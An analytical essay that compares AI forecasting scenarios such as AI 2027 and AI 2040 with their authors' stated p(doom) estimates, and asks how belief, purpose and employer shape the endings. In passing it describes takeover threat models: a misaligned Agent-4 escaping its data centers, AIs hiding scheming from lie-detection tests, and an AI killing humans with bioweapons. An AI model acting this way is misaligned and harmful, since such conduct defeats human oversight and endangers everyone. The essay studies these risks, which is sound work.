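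The Inference reviewer also disagreed with steps that the race ending depends on. In the story, automated coders speed up AI research fivefold. The reviewer expected a speedup somewhere between 20 percent and threefold, because AI companies are mainly short of computing power for experiments. The reviewer also found it unrealistic that American officials would be "jubilant" at the chance of a decisive victory over China, arguing that great powers fear anything that upsets nuclear deterrence, so both governments would want ways to check what the other could do. A writer who held these beliefs and used the same method might well have had the committee vote the other way.

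### The hopeful branch

After finishing the race ending, the team returned to the committee's decision and wrote another branch. *AI 2027* describes it as the path they thought most likely to leave humans in control, given the same starting point. By then, in October 2027, China has already stolen one of OpenBrain's models, Agent-4 exists, and American leaders have only a couple of months to spare. This rules out any good future that depends on slower progress, better security or an earlier treaty. The branch can therefore look much less likely than the team considered a good future to be overall.

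In this version, the committee slows down. It locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts, and the company switches to a safer way of building AI. The new systems turn out to be aligned, although nobody has had time to make sure. China's AI is still misaligned, and the American AI makes a deal that gives China's AI some of the resources in space. Enough committee members vote to keep the 2028 presidential election fair. Poverty disappears, and by 2030 the United States effectively runs a world government, but a very small group of people controls the AIs.

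Even this ending isn't the future the authors wanted. Alexander wrote at the time that it could fairly be called technofeudalism, and Lifland said it "maybe doesn't end great either". But according to a note in the print edition of *AI 2027*, most people in this world would probably do very well in the long run compared with what they expected in 2025.

Lifland told AXRP that the team first worked for a while on an ending in which the world would be safe even if a slowdown of two or three months was too short to solve alignment. Everything they came up with seemed unrealistic. If alignment takes a long time, the United States and China both have to stop for a long time, and the team couldn't find a believable way to make that happen from that point in the story. So they gave humanity good luck with the technology. Lifland agreed with his interviewer that people in this ending are luckier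 than they could reasonably expect. The team left the opposite scenario, in which governments act as the team would like, for *AI 2040*.

In a note at the end of the slowdown branch, which a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, the authors acknowledge making "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". Another reader asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, neither notices that the committee is about to lock its memory nor fights back. One of the authors called this a good objection and said he had considered it before. Among other possible explanations, he suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics. He added that the reader could treat the point as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown ending. The reader replied that doing nothing was also risky for Agent-4.

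Harms makes a similar but stronger objection in his MIRI review. He calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and says that the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, seen that a committee might shut it down, and escaped from its data centers as a precaution. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously, because leaders used to managing people will ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of AI. He thinks that if only one country paused, the other would overtake it, and that if both did, people who wanted to continue would take the models elsewhere. He also finds the orderly election too optimistic, because he expects Trump to try for a third term.

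The objection to the third-term prediction is weaker than the question of why a superhuman AI would sit still, because the prediction is a guess about one politician, while the question affects the whole branch. Harms concedes that the authors didn't mean the slowdown to be realistic, and he approves of exercises in hope as long as the writer labels them, so he disagrees with the team mostly about how unlikely the good ending is. Harms and the Inference reviewer both judged the committee's choice partly by what they already believed. Harms expects catastrophe and rejects the politics of the slowdown, while the reviewer expects slower progress and rejects the politics of the race.

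If the team thought the race ending more likely and knew that the other one relied on luck, why did they publish both? Lifland gave several reasons:

- They wanted to show what success would look like if it happened, and which decisions would separate it from failure.
- Trying to write a good ending taught them how hard it was to find one.
- They worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and they hoped to reach a wider range of readers.

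According to the note that the LessWrong reader quoted, the authors also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and they hoped to provoke more optimistic people into describing success in similar detail.

The slowdown ending in AI 2027 shows what its authors consider the most likely path to success, which may still be unlikely. Publishing two endings also doesn't show how likely they think each one is. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent could publish the same pair as someone who put it at 90 percent, and a reader who counted endings would guess 50 percent for both. The order in which the team wrote the endings is better evidence of their beliefs, because they started with the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them.

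The second ending may not have made the team seem less certain to everyone. In July 2026, Semafor described the scenario as a gloomy prediction of what happens if AI progress continues unchecked: "Humanity doesn't make it." Readers may remember extinction better than a complicated form of survival.

### Extinction was less likely than takeover

The story differs most from its authors' beliefs in the last step of the race ending, where the AI kills nearly everyone. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans is below 50 percent. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

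Lifland's main reason for thinking such an AI might spare people is that keeping them alive would take few of its resources. It would have to build its factories a bit more slowly, or move everyone somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might still do that. He also mentions a stranger possibility, that the AI might spare people as part of an implicit bargain with distant aliens who care about them. But killing everyone would also take little effort, and an AI might do it because humans were a small risk or a nuisance.

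The difference this makes is easy to calculate. Suppose an author gives a 60 percent chance to an AI takeover and a 45 percent chance to extinction if there is one. Neither figure belongs to a named member of the team. The chance of extinction is then 0.60 × 0.45, or 27 percent, and the other possibilities are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No takeover | 40% |
| Takeover with survivors | 33% |
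| Extinction | 27% |

Extinction is the least likely of the three outcomes. An author with these beliefs who wrote the most likely outcome would choose a future without a takeover. One who chose the most likely event at each step would write a takeover that people survive, since survival has a 55 percent chance at that point. Only sampling or the highest-stakes rule could produce the ending that the team published. For a co-author at exactly 50 percent, survival and extinction would have been equally likely at the last step.

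Lifland didn't say why they chose extinction, so we can only guess whether stakes influenced that choice. There is better evidence that stakes affected the speed of the story. Lifland's median for the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence is about two years, but he gives a 20 percent chance that it takes ten years or more. He said such slow transitions feel less pressing because people would have time to respond to them later. This is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but a collection of scenarios by people who reason this way will include fast, dangerous futures more often than the authors expect them to happen.

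Even careful readers can miss the distinction between takeover and extinction. Harms opened his review by saying that the authors predict a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead within six years. With the illustrative numbers above, the chance of extinction at any time is 27 percent. If only half of that comes from futures in which AI arrives early enough for everyone to be dead by 2031, the chance of extinction by then is about 13 percent, which is terrifying, but few people would call it a strong chance. Harms may have meant "effectively dead" to cover more than extinction, since he himself expects a superintelligence to domesticate people or get rid of them without needing a biological weapon. If he counts permanent captivity as effective death, his summary is closer to what the authors believed.

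### Scott Alexander's 44 percent

Scott Alexander rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, including the part where everyone dies, but the future he considers most likely ends well. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives enough numbers to compare his beliefs with the story he would tell.

Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans could not stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve. The AIs might be partly misaligned, they might obey a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered disease might happen before superintelligence is reached. This 30 percent applies only to the remaining 80 percent, so it adds 24 points and brings the total chance of either outcome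 to 44 percent.

This is close to the author at 40 percent in the first table, and Alexander, like that author under the most-likely rule, writes a good ending. In what he calls his modal scenario, AGI arrives in 2031. Companies put automated researchers to work on alignment, especially on ways to detect whether an AI is lying. Some of the AIs learn to hide their scheming from these tests, and the researchers compete with them for years. The researchers win, partly through luck, and by the time superintelligence arrives, people can trust it to finish the alignment work.

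Alexander also points out that small changes could make the same story end badly. The AIs could get better at hiding faster than the tests improve, or turn out good in some ways and bad in others. A reader who saw only the modal scenario might conclude that he isn't very worried, while one who saw only the 44 percent figure might expect him to write a catastrophe.

Alexander usually gives his p(doom) as 20 percent, a lower figure that leaves out the other 24 points. He considers reducing it further because he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Simple arithmetic might bring it down to about 12 percent. He decides against this because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and because a pause mostly postpones the danger. His real figure might be 18 percent, but he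 rounds it to 20 because people get annoyed by numbers that look too precise.

Alexander's good ending also depends on how narrowly he defines each outcome. He gives a 40 percent chance to a world in 2100 that its inhabitants consider a utopia, but only 20 percent to one that people today would also consider a utopia. He gives the same 20 percent chance to AI wanting to eliminate humanity, and a higher chance, 24 percent, to a permanently limited future. If he had to choose among outcomes this specific, he could defend several different endings as honest predictions.

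Alexander published these numbers more than a year after *AI 2027*, so they may not exactly match what he believed while rewriting it. But he presents 20 percent as a figure he has given for some time, and he said at the launch that he deserved no credit for the forecast itself. A scenario with five authors doesn't have to reflect their beliefs equally. The dates in *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo and the misaligned AI came from the team's median view, while Alexander, who made the ending memorable, thought things would probably turn out fine.

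The tabletop exercises could help show what the group expects. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how they ended, which would be closer to sampling than anything in the published story. Only about 25 games informed the scenario, so the statistics would be rough. If 15 ended in a takeover, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way. The games also wouldn't be independent evidence about the future, because the players chose to take part and the team wrote the rules. But they would show how often the team's assumptions led to catastrophe when other people made the decisions.

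## How an author's purpose and employer affect the ending

Four of the six people who wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* also wrote *AI 2027*, and they are no less worried than before. In the introduction to the new scenario, the AI Futures Project writes that the AI industry has no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence, and that this "could easily get us all killed". In the story, though, nobody builds superintelligence until 2040, most people become far richer, and humans hand power to AIs only once they have good evidence that the AIs are trustworthy. The endings differ because *AI 2027* was meant to show what its authors expected, while *AI 2040* is meant to show what they think governments should do instead.

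### What happens in AI 2040

The story starts on much the same course as *AI 2027*, but three years later, with AI due to take over AI research completely in 2030. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that when the team began writing, Larsen, the lead author, saw about an even chance of this happening by 2030. Kokotajlo expects it sooner, with a median of the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

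In 2029, the US president proposes a deal to China, and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors, and stop training new models while they set up the monitoring. Most of the world joins, and in 2030 the members agree on four principles: they will slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all AI research, let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where somebody could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed.

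This is a slowdown only compared with reaching superintelligence in 2030. The economy grows so fast that governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The others live on a "citizens' dividend" paid for by fees on computing power and robots. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and use it to work on alignment. By 2040, regulators trust the best AIs enough to let development continue toward superintelligence.

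### Which parts are predictions

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in the story is a prediction except the team's main recommendations. The deal and its four principles are recommendations, while the growth, job losses and political upheaval are the team's guesses about what would follow. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the same division by country, with America making only good decisions while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

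Some parts of the scenario mix recommendation and prediction. According to Hamamoto, the 2032 dividend pays each American adult $45,000 and people in other countries an average of $1,200. Kokotajlo said the dividend is a recommendation but the ratio is mostly a prediction, because he doubts a real government would be more generous. He would like foreigners to get more, and in the long run the same as Americans. He also admitted that the team could have made the distinction clearer before the launch.

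China's agreement counts as a prediction under Alexander's rule. He reports that the team finds it plausible because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Yet Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely. Both statements can be true if an American president is unlikely to make a serious offer.

The date in the title is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that, "just for narrative flow", the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after people hand over control in 2040. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of their alignment work, people should give them that time. The year 2040 is therefore neither the team's forecast of superintelligence nor the year it recommends.

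The authors also estimated how likely the United States is to follow each of the plans they considered. Hamamoto gives these ranges across five of the six authors:

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI program and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% |
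| C | Relies on the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25–50% |

The authors counted an indefinite halt, which they call Plan S, under "other". 80,000 Hours gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, slightly higher than the authors' 3 to 15 percent. Lifland thinks that Plan A would have a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future if governments attempted it from early 2029. Multiplying that by the authors' range gives the story's path a probability of about 1 to 6 percent. Lifland gives Plan D, the most likely plan, only a 10 percent chance of a great future. If the same people had written another predictive scenario in 2026, it would probably have ended badly.

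In the team's tabletop exercises, the ending depended a lot on whether governments followed its advice. By July 2026 the team had run about 100 games. In about ten, the players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But in roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without making research public and made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration let companies speed up again, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The team could have turned any of these games into an honest story about Plan A. It wrote one in which the plan works, with a side branch in which the plan fails because regulators approve dangerous AI by mistake.

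The intended readers also affected where the main story stops. According to Alexander, the team moved its account of how humanity divides up the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a lot of people were "freaked out" by the transhumanist ending anyway, and that part of him thinks the team should have left it out.

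The authors' fears are easier to see in what has to go right for the scenario to end well than in the ending itself. Someone who expected alignment to be easy wouldn't need inspectors in every large data center or five years of work by AIs under guard. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader named Tóth Csaba questioned another assumption, that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence involving China. He thought they were more likely to take over the AI companies, which voters dislike, and was surprised that no plan covered this. The objection is serious because it concerns how politicians would behave in a crisis, and the team says it tried to choose recommendations that politicians might adopt.

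Zvi was more forgiving in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He considered the team overly optimistic but "not crazy", and thought the plan would still work if the economic effects were much smaller. He also pointed out that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. That is a good reason to include surprises, but it doesn't do much to justify a story in which most of them are welcome.

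### Sets chosen for variety

An author can publish a set of scenarios without expecting any of them to happen. *Advanced AI*, from a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios chosen to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Each scenario has two endings, and the ten endings range from a "bright winter", in which AI becomes an ordinary tool, to a loss of control in which AI systems try to consolidate power.

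The team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by dropping those that mostly caused or resulted from others. The team dropped public backlash because backlash would mainly matter by making a treaty more likely or by pressuring companies to stop building larger models. It also dropped job losses, since they depend on what AI can do.

The team thinned out the 512 combinations of these nine yes-or-no factors by judging pairs and triplets of answers and discarding every combination that contained a rejected pair or triplet. Rejecting a single pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and merged variants when the difference wouldn't matter to a policymaker.

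Twenty outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct ties to industry, but Kokotajlo and Lifland qualified because they work at a nonprofit. The comments changed some of the endings. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. It also rewrote an ending of its fastest scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released competitive models that anyone could download.

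The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to prepare for all of them. As a result, the number of bad endings is very weak evidence of how likely the team thinks they are. If one team puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5 percent and another puts it at 60 percent, but both want ten distinct, plausible endings, both may give it one ending out of ten. Only a team that considers loss of control too unlikely to include would produce a noticeably different set.

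Authors still choose futures partly by what they believe is plausible, but also by what is relevant to their purpose. The clearest example is the team's decision to leave out futures in which powerful "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without being misused on a large scale. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is reasonable for a planning exercise, but anyone who uses the scenarios to judge whether open models are dangerous will get too gloomy an answer.

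The think tank also makes some claims about likelihood outside the stories, including its takeaway that scenarios without major disruption are unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise put their main recommendation, international cooperation between rival AI powers, in their conclusions, where they don't have to invent a government that adopts it. Readers will usually learn more about what a set's writers believe from such remarks than from the endings.

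The Foresight Institute also chose the futures in *AI Pathways* for variety, but both are hopeful. Petrini and Erkers wrote the scenarios for the institute's Existential Hope program. They picked neglected futures because they thought too much of the discussion was about AGI, short timelines and centralized control. Picking neglected futures favors ones that other scenario writers don't expect. The introduction says that each pathway is plausible under specific conditions and that the aim wasn't to prescribe a preferred outcome.

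People who are very worried about AI can help write hopeful stories about it. The contributors to *AI Pathways*, for example, include Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. According to the launch announcement, readers should not treat the scenarios as the contributors' views. To find out what people do believe, readers can look at the forecasting site Metaculus, which posted questions about milestones in both futures. The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments on those questions.

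### What company leaders write

Amodei states that *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which everything goes right. In it, AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Over the next five to ten years, medicine makes as much progress as it would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. Most diseases become preventable or curable, human lifespans may double, and poor countries catch up quickly if governments help them. Amodei says he had written little about such benefits before, partly because an AI company that talks about them can sound like a propagandist.

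Amodei's longest essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is about what could go wrong before then. He worries about AIs that develop their own goals, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, governments that use it to seize or keep power, mass unemployment, and side effects nobody has thought of. He includes AI companies among the groups that might seize power, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. He still thinks humanity can get through if it acts decisively. The two essays are consistent, but someone who read only one would have a very poor idea of what he believes.

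Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* has fewer warnings. He expects AI agents that do real cognitive work in 2025 to be followed by systems that have original insights in 2026 and robots that can do useful physical tasks by 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy become extremely abundant, but people still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to get rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He says people must solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he doesn't describe how either would happen.

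Altman and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman had gone further in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI launched, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei presented his essay as the version in which everything goes right, but Altman's later essay reads like a forecast, so it is harder to tell whether Altman had become less worried or had written about something else.

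A short, general essay also makes a happy ending easier to write. Altman's, for example, did not have to describe a vote to delay a product. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) links to proposals by Amodei, OpenAI, the White House and others, and complains that nobody has turned any of them into a scenario nearly as detailed as his team's. He argues that without such a scenario, hidden difficulties and contradictions are hard to find. Larsen has an obvious reason to prefer his team's format, but the *AI 2027* team's failure to write a realistic slowdown that made the world safe supports his argument.

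The AI Futures Project thinks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and continue their work "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil". An email Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, which later became public in a lawsuit, gives some support for this in his case. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first.

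### Whether commercial interest explains the endings

Skeptics offer a simpler explanation, that both the bright endings and the stories of overwhelming power are advertising. A company that needs customers and recruits benefits from stories in which its product cures cancer. Investors and governments may be more impressed by stories in which the product determines who rules the world. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, call the belief behind the second kind of story the "dominance doctrine". It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could cheaply neutralize everyone else's defenses.

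The theory that company leaders write what serves their interests fits almost anything they might write. Suppose a reader initially considers belief and interest equally likely to explain an essay. Suppose also that authors writing from interest produce an optimistic ending 80 percent of the time, and that sincere company leaders do so 70 percent of the time, because people who expect AI to benefit the world are more likely to start AI companies. An optimistic essay should then raise the reader's estimate that interest explains it from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If the reader would also count a frightening essay as evidence of interest, no essay could count against the theory.

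The claim that an author's purpose or employer shaped a scenario's ending is easier to test when a critic says which details would benefit which company. In 2025 the writer se gyges described *AI 2027* as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. In this reading, the fictional OpenBrain is OpenAI. OpenBrain's American competitors barely matter, and in the slowdown branch the president uses an emergency law to shut down the AGI projects of five of them and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. China's AI is always misaligned while America's may be aligned, so keeping the world safe and making sure America wins amount to the same thing. The main remedy is for OpenBrain's managers to listen slightly more to their safety staff, which se gyges considers a very weak demand.

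Others replied that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. He had also refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though he expected to lose his shares as a result (OpenAI later said it would not take them). In a footnote, *AI 2027* says that its writers are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the story does not come true. An advertisement for an AI company would also be unlikely to include an ending in which the company's product kills nearly everyone.

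According to se gyges, Kokotajlo's departure shows only that he disagreed with OpenAI about something important, and he might still have kept many of its assumptions, such as the idea that computing power decides nearly everything. This is the strongest part of the critique, since a person can leave an employer in anger and still picture the future the way people there do. But it is a claim that OpenAI shaped his thinking, not that he stood to gain from favoring the company. There is also a more ordinary explanation for OpenBrain's lead, which is that OpenAI did seem to be ahead when Lifland and Kokotajlo started writing.

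The critique also considers how people read the scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. For se gyges, this showed that *AI 2027* had worked as a warning about China. Another reader was encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause, because people in Washington usually treat any new technology as a race America must win against China. Either reader may be right about Vance, but we can't infer from his answer what the authors wanted.

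*AI 2040*, which appeared a year after the critique, is a much better test of whether the authors were working for OpenAI's benefit, because it describes what they want. Under their plan, OpenAI would have to publish how it trains its models, let dozens of competitors catch up, and put its new data centers where they could be destroyed. This would badly damage a company whose main advantage is being ahead. The authors may have other interests, but these recommendations are strong evidence that they weren't trying to benefit OpenAI.

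### Groups that depend on concern

Groups that warn about AI can have interests too. The AI Futures Project depends on donations and grants, and would probably raise less money if people stopped worrying about superintelligence. Larsen founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, before he led the work on *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation to US policymakers. MIRI's leaders have spent much of their careers arguing that superintelligence could kill everyone. If they changed their minds, they would lose some of their standing and funding.

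An advocacy group would benefit most from a scenario in which the future is terrible by default and good if people take the group's advice. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* fit this description as a pair, and so does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares follow their extinction story with a call to stop. But people who sincerely believed that the world was in danger and that they knew how to save it would write the same things, so dismissing advocates' catastrophes as fundraising has the same problem as dismissing Altman's optimism as marketing.

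Money probably distorts the advocates' writing less, for two reasons. The sums are much smaller, and many of the people who write at nonprofits could earn far more at the companies they criticize. Many of them were also worried before anyone paid them to be. Yudkowsky is an extreme case, because he started MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and later concluded that it was likely to be fatal. Reputation may be a more serious concern than money, because a forecaster who became famous for predicting disaster has a lot to lose by deciding that things will be fine.

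### Telling belief from interest

What people wrote before they had anything to gain is useful evidence. Altman's 2015 post makes it difficult to argue that he invented the danger of superintelligence to sell OpenAI's products. The post doesn't show whether running the company later made him more optimistic, or more willing to sound optimistic. But it does suggest that people's beliefs about AI can lead them to acquire a stake in it, since those who think it will be the most important technology in history are the most likely to start AI companies.

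If a leader were much gloomier about AI, or much less impressed by it, in emails and internal memos than in published essays, self-interest would better explain the difference. Altman's email to Musk matches what he was saying publicly at the time. Comparing his private and public writing from 2025, when he published *The Gentle Singularity*, would be more informative, because by then he had a company to protect.

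Statements that hurt an author's cause are stronger evidence of sincerity than statements that help it. After *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later and then earlier again, even though the later date made his warnings seem less urgent. In July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that governments were doing somewhat better than he had expected and that alignment was going somewhat worse. Someone who only wanted to frighten donors could have left out the good news. Amodei's warning about AI companies is weaker evidence, because candor may also win the trust of customers and regulators.

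The best evidence would come from people who change employers. If employers affect endings, the same writer should write more hopeful endings after joining an AI company and gloomier ones after moving to an advocacy group. Kokotajlo's case can't settle this, since his 2021 story stopped before reaching an ending and he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence in it. Researchers would need people who moved for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a layoff or a nonprofit that ran out of money. Before the move and again two years after it, they could ask a few dozen of these people to write a short scenario and privately give a probability for each ending. If the stories changed but the probabilities didn't, the new employer would have affected what people were willing to publish more than what they believed.

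## Do authors with higher risk estimates write worse endings?

No published study seems to have sorted AI scenarios by their authors' risk estimates and compared the endings, so the comparison has to be made by hand. For eight of the fourteen works in the earlier table of authors, an overall estimate from any author is hard to find. Altman has said only that his p(doom) is above zero, which is too vague to rank him, and *What 2026 looks like* stops before an ending. That leaves four works. The comparison can also include a reply to *AI 2027* by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the future that Scott Alexander considers most likely.

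### What the authors have said

A dash means that no overall figure is easy to find.

| Author | Estimate | Event and time span | When stated | Before or after the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline | Undated | He had expected catastrophe for years before the book |
| Kokotajlo | 70–80% | "Doom", undefined, no deadline | April 2025 | Same day as *AI 2027* |
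| Kokotajlo | 70% | Catastrophe in which AI takes control, no deadline | July 2026 | Four days after *AI 2040* |
| Alexander | 20% | The first AIs that humans couldn't stop want to eliminate humanity | 2026 | After *AI 2027*, alongside his own sketch |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome, no deadline | 2023, and 25% in September 2025 | Before and after his essay |
| Buterin | 12% | "Doom", undefined, no deadline | August 2025 | One month after his reply |
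| Altman | Above zero | "Doom", undefined, no deadline | October 2025 | After his essay |
| Greenblatt | — | Gives figures for what follows a takeover | 2025 | Before *AI 2040* |
| Hammond, Aschenbrenner, Clymer, Laine and the think-tank authors | — | | | |

The estimates are for such different events that ranking them is not very reliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which gives Amodei's range, also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. His own figure is 10 to 20 percent, but he says that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

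People can misread a risk estimate when its definition gets lost, as happened with Kokotajlo's 70 percent. A podcast put the number in an episode title, and many people took it as the chance of human extinction. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, points out that Kokotajlo corrected this in the interview. He meant the chance of a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as one possible form of it.

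Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, has done the most to separate these events. If AI takes over, he expects about half of the people now alive to die, but he gives only about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction within 300 years, not counting people who knowingly choose to stop existing or to turn themselves into something else. His colleague Buck Shlegeris mostly agrees, and puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. Combining these figures, the expected share of people killed by such a takeover is about 0.35 × 0.5, or 17.5 percent, and the chance that one causes extinction is 0.35 × 0.25, or roughly 9 percent. A person with these beliefs could accurately be listed in the table at 35, 17.5 or 9 percent.

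The same arithmetic could change how the authors rank. With Greenblatt's ratio, Kokotajlo's 70 percent chance of a takeover becomes a 17.5 percent chance of extinction, slightly below the 20 percent that Alexander gives to AIs that want everyone gone. But Kokotajlo need not accept that ratio, and many of the people who wrote *AI 2027* put it close to one half, which would give 35 percent.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

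In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is infected. Drones kill the survivors. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people in the same story can cure cancer and aging by 2029. It leaves aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default.

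Buterin thinks a world with such medicine could also protect itself from germs. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would reduce spread 18-fold, about enough to stop even measles, which spreads from one person to roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Sensors that read unfamiliar viral sequences in the environment would also make it much harder for a bioweapon to spread unnoticed.

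Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has an excellent bug-finding AI, developers can run it before they release their code, leaving attackers little to exploit. A person facing a brilliantly persuasive AI could have a slightly weaker AI of their own check its claims. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts, and that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he argues that defenders don't need a complete victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

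This defense needs local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control. It also fails if that AI can hack everyone's defenses at once or convince people that they don't need any. In *AI 2027*, the authorities have lost that independence by 2030, because governments rely on Consensus-1 for nearly everything and China's AI, once its strongest rival, has merged into it. Buterin's argument therefore seems weak as a prediction of who would win in mid-2030, but strong as an objection to the idea that the world must end up in that position. He draws much the same conclusion, and recommends spreading AI widely instead of helping one well-meaning company win. He also agrees with the AI safety community that a slower arrival is better, and thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and safer still in 30.

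His reply has no full ending. It comes closest to contested survival, in which humans and several AIs keep one another in check, an outcome better than extinction but worse than broad prosperity.

### Risk estimates and endings

*AI 2027* appears below with its race ending, which the authors considered more likely, and with the risk estimate of its lead author, Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* also appears with Kokotajlo's estimate, because one from Larsen, who led the work on it, is hard to find.

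| Work | Estimate | Ending | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% | Extinction | Predictive about the ending, though not about the route |
| *AI 2027* | 70–80% | Extinction | Predictive |
| *AI 2040* | 70% | Broad prosperity | Prescriptive |
| Alexander's most likely future | 20% | Broad prosperity | Predictive |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 10–25% | Broad prosperity | Shows everything going right |
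| Buterin's reply | 12% | Contested survival | Argues against another scenario |

Six works make 15 pairs. A pair supports the hypothesis if the author with the higher risk estimate wrote the worse ending, and counts against it if that author wrote the better one. Pairs with the same ending or overlapping estimates count as ties.

| Result | Pairs | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Yudkowsky with *AI 2040*, Alexander, Amodei and Buterin; *AI 2027* with Alexander, Amodei and Buterin | 7 |
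| Disagree | Buterin with *AI 2040* and Alexander | 2 |
| Tied on ending | Yudkowsky with *AI 2027*; *AI 2040* with Alexander and Amodei; Alexander with Amodei | 4 |
| Tied on estimate | *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*; Amodei with Buterin | 2 |

The seven-to-two result is fragile. It becomes seven to zero if Buterin's ending counts as equal to broad prosperity, and five to three if *AI 2027* is classified by the 20 percent risk estimate of Alexander, who rewrote its text.

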